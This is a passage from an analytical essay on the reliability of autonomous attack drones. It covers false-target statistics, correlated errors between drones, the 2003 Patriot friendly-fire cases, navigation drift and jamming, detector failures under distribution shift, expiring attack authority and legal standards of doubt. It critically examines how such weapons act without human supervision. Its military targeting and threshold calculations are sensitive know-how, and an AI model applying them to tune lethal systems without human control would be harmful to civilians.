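In a third scenario, intelligence gives an approximate position for the target, and the drone searches outwards from it to a radius of 5 kilometres. The target has about a 99 per cent chance of being within 1.5 kilometres of that position. Searching the wider circle adds only about 1 percentage point to the chance of finding it, but raises the expected number of false targets from about 35 to more than 390. With a fixed threshold and a 20 per cent cap on false target attacks, the drone attacks the real target in only 5.7 per cent of missions.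 It does much better if it is allowed to stop looking for targets once it is far from the expected position.

### Why it matters how rare the targets are

The length of a search affects how likely the drone is to attack something, and the mix of objects on the ground affects how likely that attack is to be wrong.

When real targets are also scattered at random, the share of attacks that hit real ones is:

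share correct = (d × R) / (d × R + q × F)

Here R and F are the numbers of real and false targets per square kilometre. If d is 90 per cent and q is 1 per cent, then with ten false targets for every real one, the recogniser makes on average 0.9 correct and 0.1 wrong declarations per real target, so 90 per cent of attacks are correct. With a hundred false targets for every real one, it makes 0.9 correct and 1.0 wrong declarations, so 47 per cent of attacks are correct. With a thousand, 8 per cent are correct.

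The recogniser is equally good in all three cases. On a test range with as many false targets as real ones, 99 per cent of its attacks would be correct, and its maker could truthfully report that figure. But the figure would be of very little use for predicting the share of correct attacks in a search for the last few missile launchers in a province full of lorries.

Kish and colleagues also worked through a case with several real targets, which the table shows beside their main example. The false acceptance figures and the shares of missions without an attack follow from their formulas.

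| Expected objects on the route | Cap on false target attacks | Detection probability | False acceptance probability | Attack on a real target | Attack on a false target | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 real, 25 false | None | 72.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 15% |
| 1 real, 25 false | 20% | 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20% | 32% |
| 5 real, 50 false | None | 51.3% | 1.0% | 79.3% | 16.1% | 5% |
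| 5 real, 50 false | 10% | 29.2% | 0.4% | 71.1% | 10% | 19% |

The route with 50 false targets produces fewer wrong attacks than the route with 25 because the drone can use a stricter threshold there. The route has five real targets, so a drone that misses one tank will probably meet another. A drone looking for a single valuable target has no other target to find if it misses, so its designers are under more pressure to loosen the threshold.

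### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume that all objects are stationary, that false targets are scattered at random, that the recogniser's errors are independent, and that each drone can attack once. The examples above also assume that q changes during the flight only if someone changes the threshold, but there are several reasons to doubt this for long missions.

Kish and colleagues let the density of randomly scattered false targets vary from place to place, because the risk depends on the total number that the drone can expect to meet. Clusters are harder to handle. Vehicles gather in car parks, convoys and farmyards, so some missions meet far more of them than average. Suppose that half of all ten-hour missions meet no false targets and the other half expect to meet 100, so that the average is still 50. The overall chance of a wrong attack falls from 39 to 32 per cent, but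 it is 63 per cent for the missions that expect to meet 100. An average across a whole campaign can therefore hide places where the risk is too high for such a drone to be used.

The expected number of false targets is also a guess about what the opponent will do. The papers assume that planners can estimate it from intelligence on enemy forces, but the opponent can put out more decoys after the estimate is made, which raises n. If the decoys are convincing, q rises as well.

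The risk of a wrong attack is easier to calculate for stationary objects, because the drone covers each piece of ground once and meets each object once. A drone circling above a road for ten hours covers little new ground but keeps meeting new traffic, so its risk grows with time even though the search area does not. It may also see the same tractor on every circuit. Its decisions about that tractor are not independent, because whatever made the tractor look like a target the first time is probably still there.

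For the same reason, q has to be the error rate per object encountered. A camera can record hundreds of images of one vehicle as the drone approaches, and the software may judge many of them. If the drone attacks after the software accepts a single image as a target, an error rate of 1 per cent per image could mean a much higher error rate per vehicle. Per-image error rates from test reports therefore can't be used directly as q.

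Some drones carry several weapons and can keep searching after an attack. In the paper's main example, having unlimited weapons would raise the chance of attacking the real target from 53.5 to 72.3 per cent, because an early mistake would no longer end the search. It would also raise the chance of at least one wrong attack from 31.8 to 47 per cent. Kish describes a hypothetical commander who wants more than a 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and less than a 30 per cent chance of attacking any false target. None of the plans the commander's analysts calculate meets both conditions, and carrying more than five warheads makes almost no difference. More ammunition can make up for misses and wasted shots, but it does not help the recogniser tell objects apart.

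### When several drones share the same error

Armed forces often plan to send such drones in groups, and copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Jacques says the assumption that their behaviour is uncorrelated is not strictly valid.

His example has three types of false target. The recogniser accepts the first type 5 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and the third 20 per cent. They make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the false targets, so the average false acceptance probability is 10 per cent. Suppose one munition accepts a false target of unknown type. The object is then more likely than before to be of the third type, which the recogniser accepts most often, so the chance that a second munition also accepts it rises to 14.5 per cent. If the first munition rejects the object, the chance that the second accepts it falls to 9.5 per cent.

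The increase from 10 to 14.5 per cent is modest because no type in the example is especially deceptive. Good decoys could make it much larger. If one false target in ten were a decoy that the software always accepted, and it always rejected the other nine, the average acceptance rate would still be 10 per cent. But if one drone accepted an object, every other drone with the same software and a similar view would accept it too.

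This weakens the safeguard of letting one drone attack only if a second confirms the target. As with two sensors on one drone, the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the joint error falls from 10 to 1 per cent. In Jacques's example with three types, it falls to 1.45 per cent, but with the perfect decoy it stays at 10 per cent, so the second drone does not help. Approaching from another direction may help, because an object that looks like a launcher from one side may not look like one from another, but it helps much less against a decoy built to convince from every side.

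Confirmation can still be worthwhile against ordinary clutter. Jacques simulated two munitions searching the same path for one target, with an 80 per cent chance that a hit would destroy it. When the false target attack rate was 0.05 per square kilometre, requiring confirmation raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 per cent. At a rate of 0.005, confirmation lowered the chance slightly, from 72 to 70 per cent, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found the same pattern in simulations with several targets. Munitions that checked each other's classifications killed fewer targets when the rate was below about 0.005 per square kilometre, but did better as it rose. Both results measure military success, which is a poor guide to the value of confirmation where civilians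 are present. A commander might reasonably give up two successful missions in a hundred to prevent a smaller number of attacks on buses. Jacques also treated the two munitions' errors as independent, which probably overstates the benefit of confirmation.

Shared errors also concentrate wrong attacks in fewer raids. Suppose ten drones each search for an hour under the conditions of the running example, with no real targets present. If they search separate areas and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes a wrong attack is 39 per cent, the same as for one drone searching for ten hours. If all ten follow the same route past the same objects and always make the same decisions, the chance stays at about 5 per cent, but if one drone attacks wrongly, all ten do. The average number of wrong attacks is the same in both cases, roughly one for every two raids. A military that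 considered only how often a raid included a wrong attack would prefer the second arrangement, even though it could lead to all ten drones striking the same convoy.

### Patriot in 2003

No public record shows these effects in an autonomous drone in combat. The closest documented case is Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Crews were at the controls during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, the system operated largely automatically and its operators had been trained to trust the software.

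According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two attacks on friendly aircraft, 18 per cent of the total, hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three crew members.

The 18 per cent error rate reflects the large number of friendly flights as well as the system's ability to recognise aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, and the coalition deployed some 60 Patriot units. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions and concluded that even failures of very low probability could lead to friendly fire. The two wrong attacks amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, and the rate per observation would be lower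 still. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even this low rate was enough to make nearly one engagement in five wrong.

These comparisons are rough because nobody has published how many times Patriot's software classified a friendly aircraft, and repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent trials. Two events are also too few to establish a precise rate.

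The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several failures combined before a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, using very broad criteria based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification method. Another aircraft making the same descent with the same fault could easily have been shot down too, so this was much closer to a shared error than to a random one.

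Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects in the air, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not include information about it. The lesson for drones is that a rare error found in testing is easy to dismiss until the weapon meets tens of thousands of harmless objects.

Poor communications made the Tornado accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more involvement and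 control, but operators cannot control a drone that is out of contact.

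## What gets worse during hours or days without contact?

The search formulas use the number of objects a drone encounters, but risk also grows with time, even if the drone encounters nothing. After six hours over empty country, a drone may be several kilometres from its estimated position, have a faulty sensor, and encounter its first vehicle in light its makers never tested it in. Since launch, the people who approved the attack may also have learned of a reason to call it off.

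### Navigation error moves the search

Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, by adding up its movements since the last known point. Errors add up too. Suppose a gyroscope has a constant bias b, so it registers a slow rotation that isn't happening. After time t, the drone's estimate of which way is down is wrong by an angle of b × t. The software then counts part of gravity, about g × b × t, as sideways acceleration. Summing acceleration gives speed and summing speed gives position, so the position error is:

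error = g × b × t³ / 6

The position error from an uncorrected gyroscope bias grows with the cube of time, according to Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation: Understanding Inertial Behavior*. A manufacturer's guide, VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, lists a typical bias of 1 degree per hour for "tactical" sensors. That bias alone causes an error of about 2 metres after one minute, 210 metres after five and 1.7 kilometres after ten. The error is ten times larger with cheaper "industrial" sensors.

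Gravity eventually limits this growth by turning it into a slow oscillation with a period of about 84 minutes, but Inside GNSS notes that this helps little with low-grade sensors. Commercial airliners carry far better sensors, for which GlobalSpec's *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology, 2nd Edition* gives a typical drift of one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) per hour.

If people approve a search area 5 kilometres square and the drone's position estimate is off by 1.85 kilometres to the east or west, 37 per cent of the ground it searches lies outside that area. Planners could prevent this by leaving a margin of 1.85 kilometres inside every edge, but the drone could then search only 7 per cent of the approved area.

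A drone can stop its position error from accumulating by matching the ground against a map. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a Czech drone that won a German competition for flight without satellite navigation. It tracked its own motion with a camera and inertial sensors, and compared the heights of trees and buildings with a stored map. On eight flights of 0.5 to 1.4 kilometres, the typical position error was 8 to 53 metres with motion tracking alone and 5 to 13 metres with the map. The map helped least over open fields, where there was little to match, and on two flights it made the error slightly larger. No flight lasted more than about 17 minutes, so these results can't be extrapolated to ten hours, but they suggest that the longest stretch without landmarks may matter more than the total distance.

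An opponent can also interfere with navigation. On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit a power station chimney in Estonia while Ukraine was attacking a Russian port less than 50 kilometres away. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) gives Russian jamming and false satellite signals as a likely cause, and adds that flights of up to 1,000 kilometres can magnify small navigation errors. Estonia's defence minister counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace over the year, out of thousands sent against nearby Russian targets (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). That is less than 2 per cent, but the count leaves out drones that strayed elsewhere and any that Estonia's radars missed.

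Nobody has established why the drones strayed. The minister lists wrong settings, technical faults and Russian air defence as possible causes. According to NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia*, Ukraine claims to have intelligence that Russia redirects the drones deliberately, while a Swedish military source said Ukraine was flying close to the border on purpose, which Ukraine denies. The drones were attacking ports, so these cases are evidence about navigation, not target recognition. But if Ukraine is right, an opponent could redirect a drone that is searching for targets into an area where nobody had approved an attack.

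### Sensors and computers develop faults

The Czech flights also include a small sample of equipment failures. In about 88 minutes of total flight time, one flight ended with a software problem and another with a hardware problem. A faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the onboard computer mid-flight. When the mount that protected the sensors from vibration failed, drift rose sharply. The compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in some places, and a drone that flew 10 kilometres with that error uncorrected would end up about 5 kilometres off course. A military drone should fail less often than this competition prototype, but it would also have to work for much longer.

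Partial faults are more dangerous than faults that bring the drone down, because the drone keeps searching. Dirt on a lens or noise in an infrared sensor can change every image slightly, so that the recogniser works from images unlike those in its tests. An overheated processor may have to examine fewer images.

### The scene changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a recogniser was trained or tested in and those it operates in. A long mission makes it more likely, because a drone launched on a clear afternoon may still be searching in rain at midnight. The number of false targets also changes when a quiet road fills with morning traffic.

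Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured how weather affects object detection in simulated drone images of a city. They trained a detector in clear conditions to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. In similar conditions, 75 per cent of its detections were correct and it found 62 per cent of the objects. In the hardest of three mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, those figures fell to 16 and 14 per cent. Detectors trained in one kind of bad weather did better in the same mixture, with 40 to 46 per cent of detections correct, so more varied training can recover part of the loss.

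Real road images show a similar drop at night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes. Their average detection scores fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night and by 19 to 35 per cent in rain, but hardly at all in fog. The clear and bad-weather images came from different collections, so weather and darkness may not explain the whole change. DETR lost the most at night, and Ngu and colleagues used the same type of detector, so their simulated results may overstate the loss for other detectors.

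Even a moderate shift can raise the risk over a whole mission. In the running example, if the false acceptance probability rises from 1 to 5 per cent for the last five hours of a ten-hour mission, the chance of at least one wrong attack rises from 39 to 78 per cent.

### Why a recogniser can be confidently wrong

One might hope that the confidence score would fall as conditions worsen, so that the drone stopped attacking. But an ordinary recogniser still has to choose from its fixed list, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes. It calculates a raw score z for each class and usually converts the scores into shares of 100 per cent:

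confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

If the raw scores for tank, truck and car are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "tank" is 94 per cent. An unfamiliar object that scores −6, −9 and −10 also gets 94 per cent, although every raw score is far lower. The formula uses only the gaps between the scores, so confidence can be high even when nothing on the list fits well.

Calibration is the match between a recogniser's confidence scores and its accuracy. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 decisions with a score of 90 per cent and 100 with a score of 60 per cent. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, it is perfectly calibrated. If at night only 50 and 40 are right, the gaps are 40 and 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group, which in this night example is 0.30. A drone that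 attacks only at scores above 85 per cent would then be wrong half the time.

Detectors differ widely on this measure, and bad conditions don't make all of them overconfident. Mahin and colleagues found that three detectors from the YOLO family, which process an image in a single pass, stayed below 0.03 in all conditions, including at night. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

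The YOLO models' good average figures can hide serious errors on rare classes, because they cover all detections and the night images contained 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks. When the newest model identified an object as a truck, it was right 67 per cent of the time in clear daylight and 13 per cent at night. Military targets are usually rare too, so a low average calibration error is little evidence that a model's confidence scores are reliable for them.

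Makers can adjust a recogniser's confidence scores after training, but the adjustment may not work in new conditions. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of driving systems, standard adjustments lost most of their benefit on corrupted sensor data. An adjustment that accounted for how well the training data covered each input did better. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports that a system combining overhead optical and radar images kept its confidence close to its accuracy even under cloud.

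Good calibration doesn't restore accuracy, though. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. It also notes that a threshold chosen on familiar data doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate when conditions change.

### The intelligence goes stale

A drone can reach the right place, correctly identify an enemy tank and still make a wrong attack if the facts that justified the attack have changed. A family may have taken shelter beside the tank. Friendly troops may have captured it, or its crew may have surrendered, in which case the law of war protects them. A ceasefire may have begun. The tank can look the same in each case. A recogniser that only classifies vehicle types cannot detect a surrender, and better recognition would not help the drone detect a ceasefire.

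According to UNN, the main advantage of AI guidance is that the drone does not need constant outside control and can continue its program under electronic attack. For the same reason, it can also continue after its commanders would have stopped it.

How quickly information becomes outdated depends on the target. A bridge stays where it is, while a missile launcher may move within minutes and a market may fill with people at a known hour. If, for example, each hour brought a 5 per cent chance of a change that would make the attack wrong, the chance of at least one such change would be 40 per cent after ten hours and 91 per cent after two days. This risk grows even if the drone meets no false targets, and it adds to the risk from recognition errors.

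### Mission length and missing supervision are separate risks

A ten-hour mission under constant supervision leaves more time for errors and changes to arise than a ten-minute mission without contact, but it also gives an operator a chance to correct them. Suppose the drone attacks at the end of its mission, the 5 per cent hourly risk applies, and an operator with a working link would notice and stop 80 per cent of the attacks that had become wrong.

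| Mission length | Wrong attack, operator can intervene | Wrong attack, nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 5% |
| 10 hours | 8% | 40% |

In this example, shortening the mission cuts the risk by a factor of eight, and restoring supervision cuts it by a factor of five. The second figure assumes that the operator stops 80 per cent of these attacks, which may be too high if the operator has only a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did, or relies on the same outdated reports as the mission plan. Being out of contact is a risk even on a short flight, because a bus can arrive in the last ten seconds.

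### Self-checks and abstention

A drone could detect some of these problems by comparing its compass with its measured motion, or by checking whether its camera image has become too dark. It can be designed to abstain, meaning not attack, when it finds such a fault or when the evidence is too weak or unfamiliar. Unfamiliar images are harder to detect than these faults.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of overhead images and tested them on others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent. They also tried six methods of judging whether a single image came from the familiar collection. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the methods ranked the pair correctly 71 to 77 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). With the threshold set so that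 they judged 95 per cent of one kind of image correctly, the methods misjudged 83 to 88 per cent of the other kind.

Those figures would be bad for a drone whether the check was strict or lenient. A check strict enough to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images would also reject at least 83 per cent of familiar ones. If it rejected real targets at the same rate, a detection probability of 90 per cent would fall to about 15 per cent. Loosening the check to accept 95 per cent of familiar images would let through at least 83 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The study used whole scenes, such as coastlines, and the network still classified most of the unfamiliar ones correctly, so the results may not apply exactly to vehicles.

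Checks on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally worked better, and one method did well even with 16. Group checks suit gradual changes such as nightfall or a new landscape, but they are less likely to catch one odd vehicle on a familiar road. The drone also has to collect the images before it can decide.

Abstention can lose far fewer correct detections when a detector is already failing. Ngu and colleagues used learned rules to discard doubtful detections, for example where a pedestrian and a vehicle overlapped. In the worst weather mixture, the share of detections that were correct rose from 16 to 54 per cent, while the share of objects found fell only from 14 to 13 per cent. Per 1,000 real objects, the rules removed about 620 false detections and about 10 correct ones. But 46 per cent of the remaining detections were still wrong, and the rules changed nothing for the detectors trained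 in fog or rain.

Designers could instead let the recogniser adapt to new conditions during the flight. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that current methods have trouble recognising known classes while also rejecting unknown ones, and that they don't fully exclude unknown objects from their updates. The study used standard collections of everyday pictures, not military ones. A further objection for a weapon is that adaptation would change the software after it had passed its tests.

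If a drone holds fire when an object looks unfamiliar, an enemy can disguise real targets so that it attacks nothing. This hurts the mission but endangers civilians less than attacking the wrong object would. Holding fire on unfamiliar objects does little to prevent attacks on good decoys, because they look like familiar targets.

### Authority that expires

No onboard check can detect a ceasefire announced while the drone is out of contact, but a time limit can at least restrict how old the decision to attack becomes. The drone's authority to attack would end after a set period, or earlier if its estimated position error grew larger than the margin around the approved area.

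If a real target is equally likely to appear at any time during a ten-hour search, an authority that expires after four hours gives up 60 per cent of the chances to find it. In the illustration above, it also cuts the chance that the information has gone stale by the end of the permitted period from 40 to 19 per cent. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on the target and on who lives nearby. An enemy who learns the limit can keep vehicles under cover until it passes. The timer must also keep its count through a computer restart like the one on the Czech drone, or the permitted period could begin again in mid-flight.

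The drone can then return, which saves the munition but uses fuel. With ten hours of endurance and a search area two hours away, a drone that must come back can search for six hours instead of eight. It may also return to the wrong place if its navigation has drifted, and an enemy could follow it to its launch site.

A drone can self-neutralise by making its warhead safe or destroying itself. Either way the munition is lost, and a failed mechanism leaves explosives on the ground. The enemy can also learn about the software from the wreckage. Self-neutralisation is still worth considering because armed drones can stray, as in the Baltic incidents. Lithuania's defence minister told Reuters, as NDTV reports, that some of those drones carried explosives and could hit civilian objects. Destroying a drone in the air doesn't fully remove the danger, since debris falls on whatever is below.

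### Brief contact to renew permission

A drone could also climb or leave the jammed area once an hour to request permission to continue. If it sends a picture, an operator can check both the target and the wider situation. If it only receives a yes or no, the operator can stop it after a ceasefire but can't check whether it has recognized the target correctly. Each detour takes time from the search, and a transmission can reveal the drone's position. A drone that only receives messages avoids the risk from transmitting, but its operators learn nothing about what it has found. In both cases, the messages need strong authentication, or an enemy could forge an order to stop or permission to continue.

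The hardest choice is what the drone should do if it receives no signal at the scheduled contact. If it continues, jamming can block an order to stop, and renewal gives no protection when it is most needed. Stopping instead would let an enemy end the mission by jamming the contact. These drones are meant to avoid losing missions to jamming, but renewal works as a safeguard only if the armed force accepts some of those losses.

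## How reliable does the recognition have to be?

Attacking a decoy mainly wastes a munition, while attacking a bus or a friendly lorry may kill everyone inside, but both count as the same error in an accuracy figure. Two drones could each be right in 90 per cent of their attacks, with one making all its mistakes on decoys and the other on civilian traffic. A useful requirement therefore has to distinguish between types of false target, starting with how serious it would be to attack each one.

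### When an attack is worth the risk

Let B be the benefit of hitting a real target, C the loss from hitting a false one, and p the probability that the object in view is a real target. An attack gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth:

pB − (1 − p)C

If holding fire is worth zero, the drone should attack only when this is positive, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

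If every false target is a decoy and a wasted munition costs a tenth of what destroying a real launcher is worth, C/B is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. It therefore makes sense to attack even some objects that are probably decoys. If the false targets are vehicles with families inside, and C is 99 times B, the threshold is 99 per cent.

Most searches involve both kinds of false target. If an object has a 90 per cent chance of being a tank and a 10 per cent chance of being a decoy, then with B set at 1 and the two loss values above, the expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.01, so the drone should attack. If the chance of a decoy is instead 9 per cent and the chance of a bus is 1 per cent, the expected loss rises to 0.009 + 0.99, or about 1.0, and the drone should hold fire. Moving one percentage point from "decoy" to "bus" reverses the decision, even though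 the object is just as likely to be a tank.

The probability p depends partly on how rare real targets are, so it differs from the recogniser's confidence score. With a detection probability of 90 per cent and ten false targets for every real one, 99 per cent of attacks will be correct only if the false acceptance probability is about 0.09 per cent or lower. With a hundred false targets for every real one, the limit falls to about 0.009 per cent. The rule also assumes that the drone gains nothing by waiting. If it can circle back for a better view, the certainty required to attack on the first pass should be higher.

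### Why many lawyers reject the trade

The cost rule lowers the threshold as the target becomes more valuable. If a missile launcher is valuable enough that B equals C, a 50 per cent chance is enough, and the drone may attack a vehicle that is as likely to hold civilians as soldiers. Many lawyers object that civilians shouldn't get less protection because the target is more valuable.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises several duties that international humanitarian law imposes on every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Precautions are the feasible steps they must take beforehand, including checking what the target is. Proportionality limits the civilian harm that an attack may cause as a side effect, relative to its military advantage. It applies to harm around a military target and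 does not permit an attack on an object that may not be a military target.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that 177 states have ratified, requires attackers who are in doubt to consider a person a civilian (Article 50(1)) and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not in military use (Article 52(3)). Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the rule on objects does not cover means of transport. On their reading, an attacker using a drone against vehicles does not have to presume that an unidentified lorry is in civilian use, although the rule on persons still applies to the people in it.

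The United States is not a party to the treaty and long rejected any such presumption. Until 2023, the Pentagon maintained in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no such presumption, and warned that adopting one would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The July 2023 revision reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and said the revision also has a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

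Nasu and Watts think the new American wording goes further than the treaty because the presumption applies from the start, not only in cases of doubt. They doubt that the wording is wise and consider the presumption's place in customary law unsettled. Army legal guidance has not matched the Manual. According to a deskbook from the Army's legal school, cited in Lawfare, the United States does not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law.

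Even states that accept the rule allow some weighing. Britain applies it only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The American Manual lists the risk to civilians from a mistake and the expected military advantage among the circumstances that determine what is reasonable. These positions are closer to the cost rule than a strict reading of the treaty would suggest. But the American Manual also forbids attacks based on mere speculation, however valuable the target, and a 9 per cent chance that a vehicle is military would be hard to call anything more than speculation. The cost rule is a reasonable guide to using munitions on possible decoys. Where the object may be civilian, the cost rule can give a reason to hold fire, but it cannot by itself justify an attack.

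### Does any law or policy state a number?

The treaty rules give no percentage, and the American Manual rejects a "fixed standard of evidence or proof". It requires an honest belief, reached in good faith, that the object is a military objective.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, finds this incomplete in his contribution to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. It is like telling a jury that the defendant is presumed innocent without explaining how much proof overcomes the presumption. Good faith is a subjective test, so a commander could meet it with an honest belief that no reasonable commander would hold. Corn has proposed that the amount of information required should vary with the operational setting. His critics replied that "reasonableness" is as clear as the law can be, but both sides agreed that objective facts must support an attack.

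An autonomous drone makes this dispute more pressing. Software cannot hold an honest belief, and when the drone is out of contact, no person sees the object before the attack. The commander therefore has to form the belief before launch, about objects that no one has found yet. For that belief to be reasonable, the commander needs to know how often the recogniser is wrong and which objects it is likely to encounter.

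Military policies on autonomy and AI do not set a figure. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain requires appropriate human oversight, and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care. According to the article, published Australian doctrine has no operational standard for targets that AI recommends. The article describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike on a target that a partner's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and who has no guidance on whether 0.94 is enough. If the score were perfectly calibrated, the cost rule would permit the attack only if the harm from a mistaken strike were less than about 16 times the benefit of a correct one.

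The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Classified rules may contain reliability thresholds.

Armed forces do set numerical limits on civilian harm elsewhere. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, takes one from American practice called the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. However, this threshold limits the expected harm from a strike and does not specify how often a recogniser may mistake a bus for a launcher.

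### From a mission requirement to one per encounter

Since no public rule supplies the number, suppose that a commander accepts a mission error probability of 1 per cent. Engineers need to turn this into a false acceptance probability, q, for each object. With independent errors and no real target present, the mission error probability M over N false targets is 1 − (1 − q)^N, so:

q = 1 − (1 − M)^(1/N)

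If M is 1 per cent and N is 50, q is 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02 per cent. The drone may accept no more than about one false target in 5,000, which is fifty times stricter than the 1 per cent in the running example. When M is small, M/N gives almost the same answer.

| Permitted mission error probability | 5 false targets | 50 false targets | 500 false targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.021% |
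| 1% | 0.20% | 0.020% | 0.0020% |
| 0.1% | 0.020% | 0.0020% | 0.00020% |

A 1 per cent chance of a wrong attack may look strict for a single mission, but a campaign of a thousand missions would produce about ten wrong attacks at that rate. To keep the chance of even one wrong attack in that campaign at 1 per cent, the drones could accept only about one in five million false targets.

The calculation can also be used to set separate limits for decoys and civilian vehicles. Suppose the 50 false targets are 40 civilian vehicles and ten decoys, and the commander accepts a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle but a 20 per cent chance of attacking a decoy. If each group is treated separately, the recogniser may wrongly accept at most 0.025 per cent of the civilian vehicles and 2.2 per cent of the decoys. The civilian limit is almost ninety times stricter. A maker who reports only one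 combined false acceptance rate can't show that the drone meets both limits.

The published radar results fall far short of these limits. At the stricter of the two settings in Dougherty's study, recognisers accepted 10 per cent of non-target vehicles, 500 times the 0.02 per cent limit, and they already missed half of the real targets.

Raising the threshold would cut false acceptances further, but the drone would also attack far fewer real targets. In the main example of Kish and colleagues, tightening the cap on wrong attacks from 20 to 1 per cent lowers the chance of attacking the real target from 48.3 to about 4 per cent. Some 95 per cent of missions then end without any attack, and few armed forces would buy a drone that performs this way.

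A better recogniser could avoid this. To detect 90 per cent of real targets while accepting only 0.02 per cent of false ones, it would need a quality parameter c of about 45,000 on the researchers' curve, compared with the 100 they assumed. The curve is an assumption, so this figure does not predict how a modern drone would perform. It suggests, however, that adjusting the threshold will not be enough, and that makers would need much better sensor evidence, a shorter search or an area with fewer civilians.

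### Human performance as a yardstick

An obvious way to set the required reliability is to ask how often people make the same mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) reports on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had decided that the military value outweighed the harm, but the vast majority came from human error. According to the paper, this happened even in forces that carried out legal and policy reviews of every strike.

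This is strong evidence that human judgement is fallible, but it does not give an error rate. The analysis started from incidents of harm, so it leaves out the civilian vehicles that people looked at and correctly left alone. Two thousand errors would be an error rate of 10% in 20,000 encounters, but 0.01% in 20 million.

Many human errors also happen long before anyone looks at sensor images. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 168 civilians, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*. It cites reporting that outdated intelligence had misidentified the school, which stood beside a military installation, as a target. Maps labelled the school, and satellite images showed its sports field. An autonomous drone given the same outdated target list could repeat this planning error and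 add recognition errors of its own.

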